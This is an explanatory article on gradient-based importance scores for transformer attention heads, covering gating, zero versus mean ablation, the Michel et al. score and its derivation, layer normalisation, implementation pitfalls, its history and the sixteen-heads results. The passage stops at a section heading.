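# Gradient-Based Importance Scores for Attention Heads

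## Attention heads, gates and what it means to remove a head

A gradient-based importance score uses a derivative to estimate how much a trained neural network depends on one of its parts, without removing it. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer network that combine information from different words. The best-known score for them comes from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), who ranked the heads of trained models with it and found that they could remove many of them with little loss in performance. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and nearly all large language models now use some form of it.

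### From one head to a sum of heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

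For each token, an attention head computes a weighted sum over the tokens available to it. Say the token to be updated has the vector $q$ and the available tokens have the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The head multiplies $q$ by a matrix $W_q$ to get a *query*, and multiplies every $x_i$ by two further matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. A function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, $W_o$, brings the result back to width $d$. For head $h$, in notation close to that of Michel and colleagues:

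$$\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, q) = W_o^h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, W_v^h x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_q^h q)^\top (W_k^h x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query, key and value vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing so large that softmax puts almost all the weight on one token. With three tokens and scaled match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The four matrices stay the same after training, but the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the text, so one head can put most of its weight on the neighbouring word in one sentence and on a distant word in the next.

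A layer has $N$ such heads running in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues describe how their results combine in a way that hides the separate contributions: the layer joins the heads' weighted sums end to end into one long vector and multiplies it by a single $d \times d$ matrix, the output projection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show in one line that this equals plain addition. Cut the output projection into $N$ blocks of columns, one block per head, and write $r^h$ for head $h$'s weighted sum of values:

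$$\left[W_o^1,\; W_o^2,\; \dots,\; W_o^N\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^N \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{N} W_o^h r^h$$

Each block multiplies only its own head's output. Programmers prefer the concatenated form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The sum is much more convenient for thinking about removal, because each head has its own term that can be deleted.

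Adding heads does not normally make the layer bigger, because designers usually set $d_h = d/N$. A model of width 512 with 8 heads, for example, gives each head 64 dimensions. Each head then has four matrices of $d \times d/N$ entries, so the whole layer has $4d^2$ weights (leaving biases aside) whatever $N$ is. At width 512, that is about a million weights per attention layer and, with 8 heads, 131,072 per head. However, each head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional space. If every head had the full $d$ dimensions, the layer could express strictly more than single-headed attention, as Michel and colleagues point out, but it would also need $N$ times the weights.

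### The gate

The attention part does not replace a token's vector. It computes a change and adds it to the vector that came in, an arrangement called a residual connection. Michel and colleagues put a number $\xi_h$ in front of each head's term in the sum. With the residual connection written out, and the normalisation step that rescales the vectors left aside, the layer computes

$$x + \sum_{h=1}^{N} \xi_h \, \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, x)$$

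When every $\xi_h$ is 1, this is the original model. Setting one of them to 0 removes that head's term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged, because heads in the same layer do not depend on one another. Even if every gate in a layer is 0, the incoming vector $x$ still passes through to the feed-forward part and the layers above. A trained network can therefore still run after heads are removed. But removing a head changes the input to later layers, which may change their attention weights, so a gate's effect on the final output includes all the changes downstream.

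The gate $\xi$ covers both a head's direct contribution to the model's output and its indirect effect through the input to later layers. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, put weights only on each head's direct contribution to the output of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They note that this leaves out the indirect effect.

Michel and colleagues call $\xi_h$ a mask variable and allow it only the values 0 and 1. The name "gate" comes from later work such as *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021), where the variable can take any value between 0 and 1. Derivatives with respect to $\xi_h$ need this wider range, because a derivative makes sense only for a quantity that can change by a small amount.

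The gate has to act before the output projection mixes the heads. After the projection, the layer's output is a vector of $d$ numbers, and a programmer may mistakenly zero the 64 of them that seem to belong to head 3. But each of those 64 numbers now has contributions from all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing an existing implementation and measured its effect on results for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. On a task of copying a repeated word sequence, the effects that the faulty method assigned to the 144 heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The code still runs with this mistake, so a published head ranking is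 reliable only if the gate was applied in the right place.

### Zero or the average

A gate at 0 replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. In the arithmetic this is removal, but training never exposed the later layers to a zero in that place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and $\delta_h(x)$ is the deviation from that average on the current text $x$. Zeroing the head's output removes both terms. The usual alternative, mean ablation, replaces the output with $\mu_h$ and so removes only the deviation.

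The difference can be large. For example, a head might add about 10 in some direction on every input, varying by only 0.1. Its output carries almost no information about the text, but later layers have adapted to the constant 10, which zeroing removes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave this reason in *Interpretability in the Wild* for preferring averages when studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They had also found that zeroing gave noisy results. Using an average requires choosing which texts to average over. Wang and colleagues chose sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have kept some of the information they wanted to remove.

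Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure this problem on the same model and task. A replacement value deletes information about the input, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To isolate the harm from deletion, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component (attention heads and feed-forward blocks together), this constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the average did, so most of the damage from zeroing on this task did not come from lost information. Zeros and averages also distort the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful replacement, the component's output on the same sentence with different names, and found a rank correlation of 0.590 for zeros and 0.825 for averages.

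Whether a head's output is replaced with zeros or with an average seems to matter less for the heads most important to a task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school mathematics problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages, a gap well within the spread between repeated runs. Zeros probably mislead most about heads in the middle and at the bottom of a ranking, which are the ones that someone pruning a model has to choose between. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zeros and averages as two points on one continuous scale, with the position of zero varying from prompt to prompt.

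As $\xi_h$ goes from 1 to 0, the gate of Michel and colleagues shrinks the head's output towards the zero vector rather than $\mu_h$, so any derivative with respect to $\xi_h$ has zero as its baseline. To shrink the output towards the average instead, a gate would have to multiply only $\delta_h(x)$.

### Derivatives, and two reasons to remove a head

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For most language tasks it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 means a loss of 0.01. The *derivative* of the loss with respect to a gate is the rate at which the loss changes as the gate moves slightly. If the derivative at $\xi_h = 1$ is 0.2, turning the gate down to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.002. The derivative gives only a guess about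 how the loss changes as the gate goes from 0.99 to 0. *Backpropagation* is the standard method for computing derivatives in a neural network. It applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input, and one backward pass yields the derivative with respect to every weight in the network. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the weights. The importance score is the average size of a gate's derivative over many examples, computed without changing the weights.

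People remove heads for two reasons, which call for different standards of evidence. *Pruning* aims to make the model smaller or faster without losing quality. Setting a gate to 0 doesn't achieve this by itself, because the computer still calculates the head's output before multiplying it by zero. The model becomes smaller or faster only once someone deletes the head's four matrices. *Ablation* aims to find out what a head contributes. Zero is the natural replacement for a pruned head's output, but a constant average can also be added to the layer's bias with almost no effect on size or speed. Zeroing also disrupts the model more. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both replacements while cutting models down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components under zeroing to maintain good performance.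 For ablation, zeroing supports a narrower conclusion. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it, but treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head when all of the head's output disappears.

### The models and their scores

The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues has two halves. The *encoder* processes the source sentence, and the *decoder* produces the translation one token at a time. Attention occurs in three places:

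- In encoder self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence, and every token can draw on every other.
- In decoder self-attention, they all come from the translation so far. The model blocks later positions, because at the time of use those words do not exist yet.
- In encoder-decoder attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder's output. This is the only route by which the source sentence reaches the translation.

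Michel and colleagues used a large English-to-French Transformer with 6 encoder layers, 6 decoder layers and 16 heads in every attention layer. It has 96 heads each for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and encoder-decoder attention, or 288 in all.

The usual score for translations is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many short runs of words, normally one to four words long, a translation shares with a human reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. The English-to-French model scores 36.05 on its test set before any heads are removed. For a sense of scale, Vaswani and colleagues trained otherwise equal English-to-German models with different numbers of heads. The model with a single full-width head reached 24.9 BLEU, those with 8 and 16 heads both reached 25.8, and the one with 32 heads reached 25.4. Training with 8 or 16 heads instead of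 one therefore raised the score by about 0.9 points. These results don't show how many heads a model still needs once it is trained.

The other model in the 2019 experiments is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built from the encoder half alone. It has only self-attention, and every token can draw on context to its left and right. Devlin and colleagues first trained it to predict hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia, then trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on particular tasks. The base version has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 (so again 64 dimensions per head) and 110 million weights. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned it on MultiNLI and measured its accuracy at classifying whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-2 small has only a decoder, like most large language models since.

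### Too many subsets

BERT's base version has $12 \times 12 = 144$ heads. Setting one gate to 0 at a time takes 144 evaluations, plus one for the intact model, which is tedious but possible. Testing all pairs takes 10,296 evaluations, and testing all triples takes 487,344. But each head can be kept or removed, so there are $2^{144}$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$, possible subsets. Fixing the subset size hardly helps, because there are still about $1.5 \times 10^{42}$ ways to keep exactly half of the heads. The translation model has 288 heads and so about $5 \times 10^{86}$ subsets.

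Searching those subsets is not feasible, and testing heads one at a time does not show which sets can be removed, since two heads may each be dispensable while the pair is not. Michel and colleagues therefore gave each head a score and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. Ranking 144 heads leaves at most 144 cuts to test, but which heads each cut removes depends on how the score is computed.

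## The importance score: from a gate to a ranking

Michel and colleagues built their importance score from the derivative of the loss with respect to a head's gate. The derivation is short, but it requires choosing what to differentiate, where to take an absolute value, and how to compare heads in different layers. People who used the score later have not all made the same choices.

### From the removal effect to a derivative

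For one example $x$, the removal effect of head $h$ is the loss with its gate closed minus the loss with its gate open, while all other gates stay at 1:

$$\Delta_h(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h = 1)$$

A positive value means that the model does worse without the head. Getting this number exactly requires a separate run of the model for each head. The cheap alternative is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the loss curve by the straight line that touches it at $\xi_h = 1$:

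$$\mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h) \approx \mathcal{L}(x;\, 1) + (\xi_h - 1)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h = 1}$$

Setting $\xi_h = 0$ gives

$$\Delta_h(x) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h = 1}$$

The minus sign is needed because removing a head lowers its gate. If the derivative is $-0.2$, the loss falls as the gate opens, so closing the gate should raise the loss by about 0.2.

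This estimate is exact only if the loss changes at a constant rate as $\xi_h$ goes from 1 to 0. Suppose the loss is $0.1 + 0.2(1-\xi_h) + 0.5(1-\xi_h)^2$. Its derivative at $\xi_h = 1$ is $-0.2$, so the estimated effect of removing the head is 0.2, but the loss actually rises by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8. The estimate misses 0.5 because the first derivative at one point doesn't measure curvature.

The importance score of Michel and colleagues drops the sign on each example and averages over the data:

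$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The 2019 paper describes the score as the model's expected sensitivity to the gate. A 2020 blog post on the work of Michel and colleagues describes it more specifically as an approximation to $\mathbb{E}_x|\Delta_h(x)|$, the average size of the change in loss in either direction. Someone pruning a model usually cares about a different quantity, the change in the average loss.

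### The head's output times its gradient

The chain rule turns the derivative into something easier to interpret. Write $a$ for the head's output vector and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, meaning the vector of derivatives with respect to each of its entries. The gate multiplies every entry of $a$ by the same number, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h = 1} = a^\top g$$

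This is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Its value is the same whether $a$ is the head's output before or after its block of the output projection, because scaling a vector before applying a matrix gives the same result as scaling it afterward.

If a head has output $(2, -1)$ and gradient $(0.5, 1)$, the inner product is $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$, so its score on this example is zero even though the gradient has a length of about 1.12. If the gradient were $(0.5, -1)$, which has the same length, the inner product would be 2. The score depends on the gradient's direction as well as its length because closing a gate shrinks the output along the straight line towards the zero vector, and the derivative measures only how the loss changes along that line. In the first case the gradient is perpendicular to the line, so shrinking the output slightly leaves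 the loss almost unchanged, although a small change to the output in some other direction would affect it more.

The importance score is therefore not a gradient norm, though people often loosely call it "the size of the gradient". A head whose output is close to zero scores close to zero even if the gradient is large, which is sensible because removing the head changes almost nothing.

*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) does use gradient norms. It computes the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for each of the head's query, key and value matrices, averages each length over examples and multiplies the three averages. By default it differentiates the length of the model's output vector, but it can use the task loss instead. The score measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the head's weights, and doesn't approximate the effect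 of shrinking the head's output to zero.

Some papers cite one quantity and write down the other. Do, Saran and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning for Performance*, trained a multilingual version of BERT to recognise idioms and metaphors in Konkani, an Indo-Aryan language spoken on India's western coast. They cite the 2019 score and describe it as sensitivity to a head's removal, but their formula is

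$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}^{(h)}}\right|$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(h)}$ is the head's output rather than its gate. Here the derivative is a vector, so the formula needs a further rule for turning it into one number. Their text suggests an average of absolute values. For the gradient $(0.5, 1)$ that would give 0.75, where the score of Michel and colleagues gives 0.

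The difference may not have affected which heads Do and colleagues removed. They pruned only heads with a score of exactly zero, 12 of the 144 for each task. If the gradient at a head's output is zero on every example, its inner product with the output is also zero, so these heads would have scored zero under the original definition too. (A head can also score zero under the original definition when its gradient isn't zero, as the example above shows.) But exact zeros are odd in a trained network. Each layer has 12 heads, so one possible explanation is that the gradients never reached one of the layers. After pruning, accuracy on idioms rose from 0.82 to 0.83, while accuracy on metaphors fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The metaphor test set had only 40 sentences, so the fall amounts to about four sentences and is weak evidence that the removed heads mattered.

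### One gate for every token

A head produces an output at every token, and one gate multiplies all of them. With $a_t$ for the output at token $t$ and $g_t$ for the gradient there, the derivative for one example is a sum over positions:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_t a_t^\top g_t$$

*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) writes a head's score on an example as a single inner product between two tables of numbers, each with one row per token. The absolute value comes after the sum, so contributions from different tokens can cancel. If three tokens contribute $+0.5$, $-0.4$ and $-0.1$, the head's score is 0, whereas taking the absolute value at each token first would give 1.0.

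Pruning closes the gate at all positions together, so a pruning score should estimate the net effect, including this cancellation. But a score of zero is misleading for someone who wants to know what the head does, because the head influences the loss at all three tokens.

The cancellation also makes the score depend on what counts as one example. In BERT's sentence-pair task, each example is one pair with one label and one loss. A language model makes a prediction at every token, and its loss on a passage is the sum or average of the losses on those predictions. Scoring the heads on passages of 1,000 tokens can therefore give a low score to a head that helps some predictions and hurts others. Splitting the same text into single sentences lets fewer of these effects cancel, so the head's average score per token stays the same or rises, provided that the model still has the same context for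 each prediction.

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, study models that reason about images and text. They split the loss as finely as possible, computing it for one predicted token at a time, so effects on different predictions cannot cancel before the absolute value is taken. Within each prediction, one gate still scales the head at every position. Their correction method rightly scales heads before the output projection, but their description of the scoring puts the gates after it, the mistake that Huang found in another implementation. If their code does the same, the resulting maps do not show the importance of individual heads.

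### Why the absolute value

Suppose a head has derivatives of $+0.4$, $-0.4$ and $+0.1$ on three examples. Their average is about 0.03, but the average of their absolute values is 0.3. Michel and colleagues report that taking the absolute value is "crucial", because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel out.

This explanation isn't quite enough, because when the aim is to keep the average loss low, decreases in loss on some examples do offset increases on others. Suppose a second head has a derivative of $-0.1$ on every example. To first order, removing the head above would lower the average loss by about 0.03, and removing the second would raise it by 0.1. But their importance scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ranking removes the second head first, even though removing the other would give a lower average loss.

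A better reason comes from training. Multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ has the same effect as multiplying its output matrix $W_o^h$ by $\xi_h$, and training adjusts $W_o^h$ to make the average loss small. At a minimum of the average training loss, no small change to $W_o^h$, including shrinking the whole matrix slightly, alters that average to first order. The signed average of the gate's derivative over the training data is therefore zero for every head, even the essential ones. In practice it is only near zero, because training stops before an exact minimum and often includes a penalty on large weights. A ranking by signed averages would largely reflect these two effects.

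Derivatives on individual examples can be large even when they average to zero, because raising the gate may lower the loss on one example and increase it on another. The importance score averages the absolute values of these derivatives, so it measures their size regardless of sign. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, the score equals about 0.8 times their standard deviation. In a well-trained model, the score therefore mostly reflects how much a head's effect varies between examples. A head with large effects on many examples will tend to have a high score, which makes the score a plausible guide to importance, though it doesn't directly estimate how much worse the model gets on average when the head is removed.

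Choi and colleagues offer a more formal defence. For a set of heads in one layer, they bound the increase in average loss from removing them:

$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; \sum_{h\ \text{removed}} I_h \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{h\ \text{removed}} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A_h \rVert^2$$

Here $A_h$ is the table of the head's outputs, $\lVert A_h \rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss can curve as the outputs change. For a fixed number of removed heads, choosing those with the lowest scores makes the first term as small as possible. This justifies the choice only if the second term is small. For example, if two heads have scores of 0.01 and 0.02, each has $\lVert A_h \rVert^2 = 4$, and $\beta = 0.1$, then the first term is 0.03 and the second is 0.4, so the scores account for very little of the bound.

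Choi and colleagues argue that normalisation inside the model usually keeps the second term smaller than the first. Their explicit value for $\beta$ assumes that the heads' outputs pass through one linear projection straight into the loss. In a 12-layer model, this assumption fails for nearly every head because feed-forward and further attention layers lie between the head and the loss. A bound of this kind can also show only that a set of low-scoring heads is safe to remove, not that a high-scoring head is needed.

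Dropping the sign can also make a harmful head look important. If a head's derivative is $+0.3$ on every example, the first-order estimate is that the model would do better without it. But its importance score is 0.3, the same as for a head that helps by that amount every time, so ranking by this score makes the harmful head less likely to be removed. Lu and colleagues use absolute values for their importance maps but suggest keeping the signed version as well, to separate heads that support a prediction from heads that work against it.

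### Normalising within each layer

The raw scores are not yet the ranking. Following a recommendation from earlier work on pruning image networks, Michel and colleagues divide the scores in each layer by their $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\tilde I_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{h' \in\, \text{layer}} I_{h'}^2}}$$

Suppose one layer has two heads with raw scores of 3 and 4, and another has two heads with raw scores of 0.03 and 0.04. Dividing each score by its layer's ℓ2 norm, 5 for the first layer and 0.05 for the second, gives 0.6 and 0.8 in both layers. This keeps the order within each layer but removes the hundredfold difference between them. Pruning by raw score would remove both heads of the second layer before either head of the first. After normalisation, the lower-scoring heads of the two layers tie, and so do the higher-scoring ones.

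Normalising by layer is useful if raw scores differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance, such as the typical size of the vectors at each depth. Lu and colleagues give robustness to these differences as their reason for normalising. Normalising also makes the ranking less likely to remove all of a layer's heads early. In a layer of 16 heads, the highest normalised score is at least $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$, and the average is at most 0.25. So the top head in each layer scores at least as high as the average score in any other layer.

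The disadvantage is that a head's rank now depends on the other heads in its layer. In a layer with raw scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1, each of the weaker heads gets about 0.10 after normalisation. In a layer where all four heads have a raw score of 1, each gets 0.5. Two heads with the same estimated effect on the loss can therefore rank far apart if one of them shares a layer with a dominant head. If the differences between layers are real, normalisation discards information about them.

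Lu and colleagues divide each score by the sum of the scores in its layer instead of the $\ell_2$ norm, which turns scores of 3 and 4 into about 0.43 and 0.57. Alternatively, they divide every score by the total across the model, which gives the same ranking as the raw scores.

### The procedure and its cost

Put together, the method has these steps:

1. Take a trained model, set every gate to 1 and choose a set of examples for scoring.
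2. Run the model forward on an example and compute the loss.
3. Run backpropagation to get the derivative of that loss with respect to every gate, and record the absolute values.
4. Repeat for all the examples and average the absolute values for each head.
5. Divide the averages in each layer by the layer's $\ell_2$ norm.
6. Sort all the heads in the model from lowest to highest.
7. Close the gates of the lowest-scoring 10%, measure the model's performance, and continue in steps of 10%.

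None of these steps changes the weights of the heads that remain. Michel and colleagues computed the scores on the training data or a part of it. For the English-to-French model, they used news test sets from 2009 to 2012 and measured the pruned model's BLEU on the 2013 set, so they did not rank the heads on the same sentences they used to test the pruned model.

Step 3 saves computation because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the gates at once. Exact removal takes 145 forward passes per example for BERT and 289 for the translation model, including one for the intact model. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring all the heads takes the equivalent of about three forward passes. Exact removal therefore takes about 48 times as much computation for BERT and 96 times as much for the translation model. In practice, the gap for translation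 can be larger, because measuring BLEU requires generating whole translations token by token, while the loss needs only one pass over an existing reference translation. The backward pass needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass. Michel and colleagues note that estimating the score is no slower than training.

The advantage shrinks if the scores have to be recomputed as heads are removed. Ten rounds of scoring, one for each 10% of heads, take as much compute as about 30 forward passes per example. Guo and Sheridan recompute their own score after every removal. For BERT's 144 heads, that takes 144 rounds, or the equivalent of about 432 forward passes per example, which is more than the 144 needed to test the exact removal of each head once. An exact search that retests the remaining heads after every removal would take $144 + 143 + \dots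 + 1 = 10{,}440$ passes.

### One ranking or many

It is hard to tell from later papers whether the 2019 experiments recomputed the scores during pruning. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, which used the method as a baseline, describes the scores as recomputed each time a certain number of heads is removed. Guo and Sheridan classify the method as using "static importance scores", computed once before pruning, but elsewhere in the same paper they cite it for the claim that importance needs to be re-evaluated after every removal.

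Michel and colleagues' wording leaves it unclear whether they score the heads once or repeatedly. They call their algorithm greedy and iterative, which suggests repeated scoring. But they also write that they sort all the heads by score and then remove them one by one, which suggests a single ranking. The blog post on their work also suggests a single ranking, since it uses "10% pruned" to mean removing the heads with the 10% lowest scores and doesn't mention any later round of scoring.

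The best-known public implementation, a script for scoring and pruning heads called *run bertology*, does recompute the scores. It comes from Hugging Face, a company that maintains a widely used library of transformer models and describes the features behind the script as mainly adapted from Michel's work. By default, the script closes 10% of the gates, measures performance, recomputes all the scores with those gates closed, and closes the next 10%. It stops once performance falls below a chosen fraction of the original.

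Only parts of the script come from Michel and colleagues' code, so we can't use it to determine what the original experiments did. The published descriptions suggest a single ranking, though not conclusively. Ranking the heads once can give a different result from re-ranking them during pruning, because a head may become more important after another head that did similar work is removed.

If someone recomputes the scores after pruning and normalises only over the remaining heads, the last head left in a layer always gets a score of exactly 1, the highest possible value, however little it does. The Hugging Face script avoids this, perhaps by accident, because it includes the closed gates when it calculates each layer's norm. The derivative with respect to a closed gate is usually not zero, since opening the gate a little would still change the loss. A head's normalised score therefore depends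 partly on heads that are no longer active.

### Per example or per batch

The formula takes the absolute value separately for each example. But programs normally process examples in batches, and when a batch shares one set of gates, backpropagation returns only the derivative of the combined loss, in which derivatives of opposite sign have already cancelled. If the three examples with derivatives of $+0.4$, $-0.4$ and $+0.1$ form one batch with an averaged loss, the result is 0.03, and taking the absolute value afterwards makes no difference. As batches grow, the score approaches the absolute value of the average derivative, which is close to zero for every head in a well-trained model.

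The Hugging Face script takes the absolute value once per batch. Its default batch size is 1, so the default appears to match the formula. Raising the batch size to save time changes the score, and the script gives no warning.

A user raised a further problem on the company's forum in *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad*. PyTorch, the software underneath, adds each new derivative to the stored one unless the program resets it, and the script doesn't reset the gates' derivatives between batches. Even at batch size 1, then, the script adds up absolute values of running totals. In the example, the running totals are 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which gives an average of about 0.17 instead of 0.3. If the same three examples arrive in the order $+0.4$, $+0.1$, $-0.4$, the totals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the average is about 0.33. The score therefore wrongly depends on the order of the data.

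If a head's derivatives have a nonzero signed average $m$, their running total after $n$ examples is about $nm$, which eventually outweighs the random fluctuations. On a long data set, the ranking therefore approaches a ranking by the size of the signed average, and the absolute value no longer serves the purpose for which Michel and colleagues introduced it. Published results that used this script without a correction may therefore be based on a different score from the one they cite.

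With the chain-rule form, a program can use large batches and still compute the score as correctly defined. After one backward pass, it has every example's head outputs and the gradients at those outputs. It can compute the inner product for each example and take the absolute values before averaging them. Giving each example its own copy of the gates achieves the same thing. With either method, the program should sum the losses in the batch, or average them and multiply the result by the batch size.

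The script also differs from the 2019 procedure by computing the scores on the same development set it uses to measure the pruned model's performance. This could make the pruned model look slightly better than it would on new examples.

### Where the score came from

The gate and its derivative are much older than the transformer. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky attached a coefficient $\alpha_i$, which works like the gate $\xi_h$, to the output of each unit in a small network. They called it the unit's "attentional strength", though it has nothing to do with attention heads. They wanted the difference in error with and without each unit. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they approximated it by $-\partial E/\partial \alpha_i$ at $\alpha_i = 1$, where $E$ is the error. Their derivation is the same as the one above, but for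 units instead of heads.

Mozer and Smolensky treated the derivative differently. They kept its sign, so a unit whose removal seemed likely to help would go first. Because the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, they smoothed it with a running average that weighted the previous estimate at 80% and the new derivative at 20%. They trained on the squared difference between output and target but computed the derivative from the absolute difference, because the squared error badly underestimates a unit's relevance once the outputs are close to their targets. Using a separate error function may also explain why they could keep the sign. A minimum of one error function is generally not a minimum of another, so the signed average need not vanish. Michel and colleagues instead use the task's own loss. After each removal, Mozer and Smolensky retrained the network and computed the relevances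 again.

This worked well on small problems. One task was to tell two groups of toy trains apart using seven features. Only two of the 21 possible pairs of features were sufficient, so random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time. The method found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. In another task, only the first of four inputs was needed. Its exact removal effect was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was only 0.46, but both measures ranked it far above the other three. The estimate predicted the size of the effect poorly but still identified the right input. Mozer and Smolensky were also somewhat surprised by how often they could remove a hidden unit without further training and still meet their performance criterion. Michel and colleagues later found something similar for attention heads.

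Mozer and Smolensky mention that Yann LeCun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) scores individual weights by second derivatives, which measure the curvature that a first-order score leaves out. This makes sense for a trained network, where the average first derivative with respect to every weight is close to zero. Michel and colleagues avoid the same problem by taking absolute values before averaging.

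The score's direct predecessor appears in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2017) by Molchanov and colleagues, which deals with a type of network common in image recognition. Michel and colleagues describe their score as equivalent to that paper's Taylor expansion method, and they also adopted its normalisation by layer. The gate, the derivative and the rescaling therefore all existed before 2019. One reviewer of the paper by Michel and colleagues called removing parts after training "a very familiar idea" in network pruning, and thought the paper's value lay mostly in its experiments.

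## What the sixteen-heads experiments found

Michel and colleagues first closed gates in the translation model and in BERT and measured the damage directly, for single heads and then for nearly whole layers. These tests led to the paper's best-known claim, that some layers need only one head. The researchers used the importance score only to remove heads from every layer at once, which led to the claim that 20% to 40% of a model's heads are removable.

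### Removing one head

In its simplest experiment, "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" closed each head's gate in turn, kept all the other heads and measured performance again. It measured translation by BLEU on the 2013 news test set, and BERT by accuracy on MultiNLI's "matched" validation set, whose sentence pairs come from the same kinds of text as the training data. In both models, removing a single head usually made very little difference.

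The detailed results cover the translation model's 96 encoder self-attention heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to BLEU for only 8 of them, and in 4 of those cases BLEU went up. From a starting score of 36.05, the largest drop was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. Michel and colleagues called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.01, meaning a difference at least that large would appear less than 1% of the time if the head made no real difference. Across 96 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result, so most of the eight are probably real.

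Of the 96 removals, 71 raised BLEU, but this doesn't mean that the model has 71 harmful heads. Most of the gains are below 0.1 points, and training minimises loss on the training data rather than maximising BLEU on this test set. Adding the changes together also doesn't predict the effect of removing several heads at once. They sum to a gain of about 2.6 points, but nobody would expect the model to translate better without any encoder self-attention. Michel and colleagues qualify their conclusion, writing that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

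Michel and colleagues then repeated the test on different text to check whether the same heads matter there. For translation they used MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments, and for BERT they used the "mismatched" MultiNLI set, which has kinds of text that don't appear in the training data. In both cases, the effects of removing each head on the original and new data sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have large effects on the other. The researchers take this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important.

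That claim is too strong, since both comparisons stay within one task. A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one data set account for only a quarter of the variation in the effects on the other. A few heads with large effects can produce that correlation even if the other heads' effects don't agree at all across the two data sets. Noise in the small effects would also lower the correlation, so the result doesn't show that these heads' effects disagree. The evidence is therefore better for the top of the ranking than for the bottom, where pruning starts.

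### One head per layer, one layer at a time

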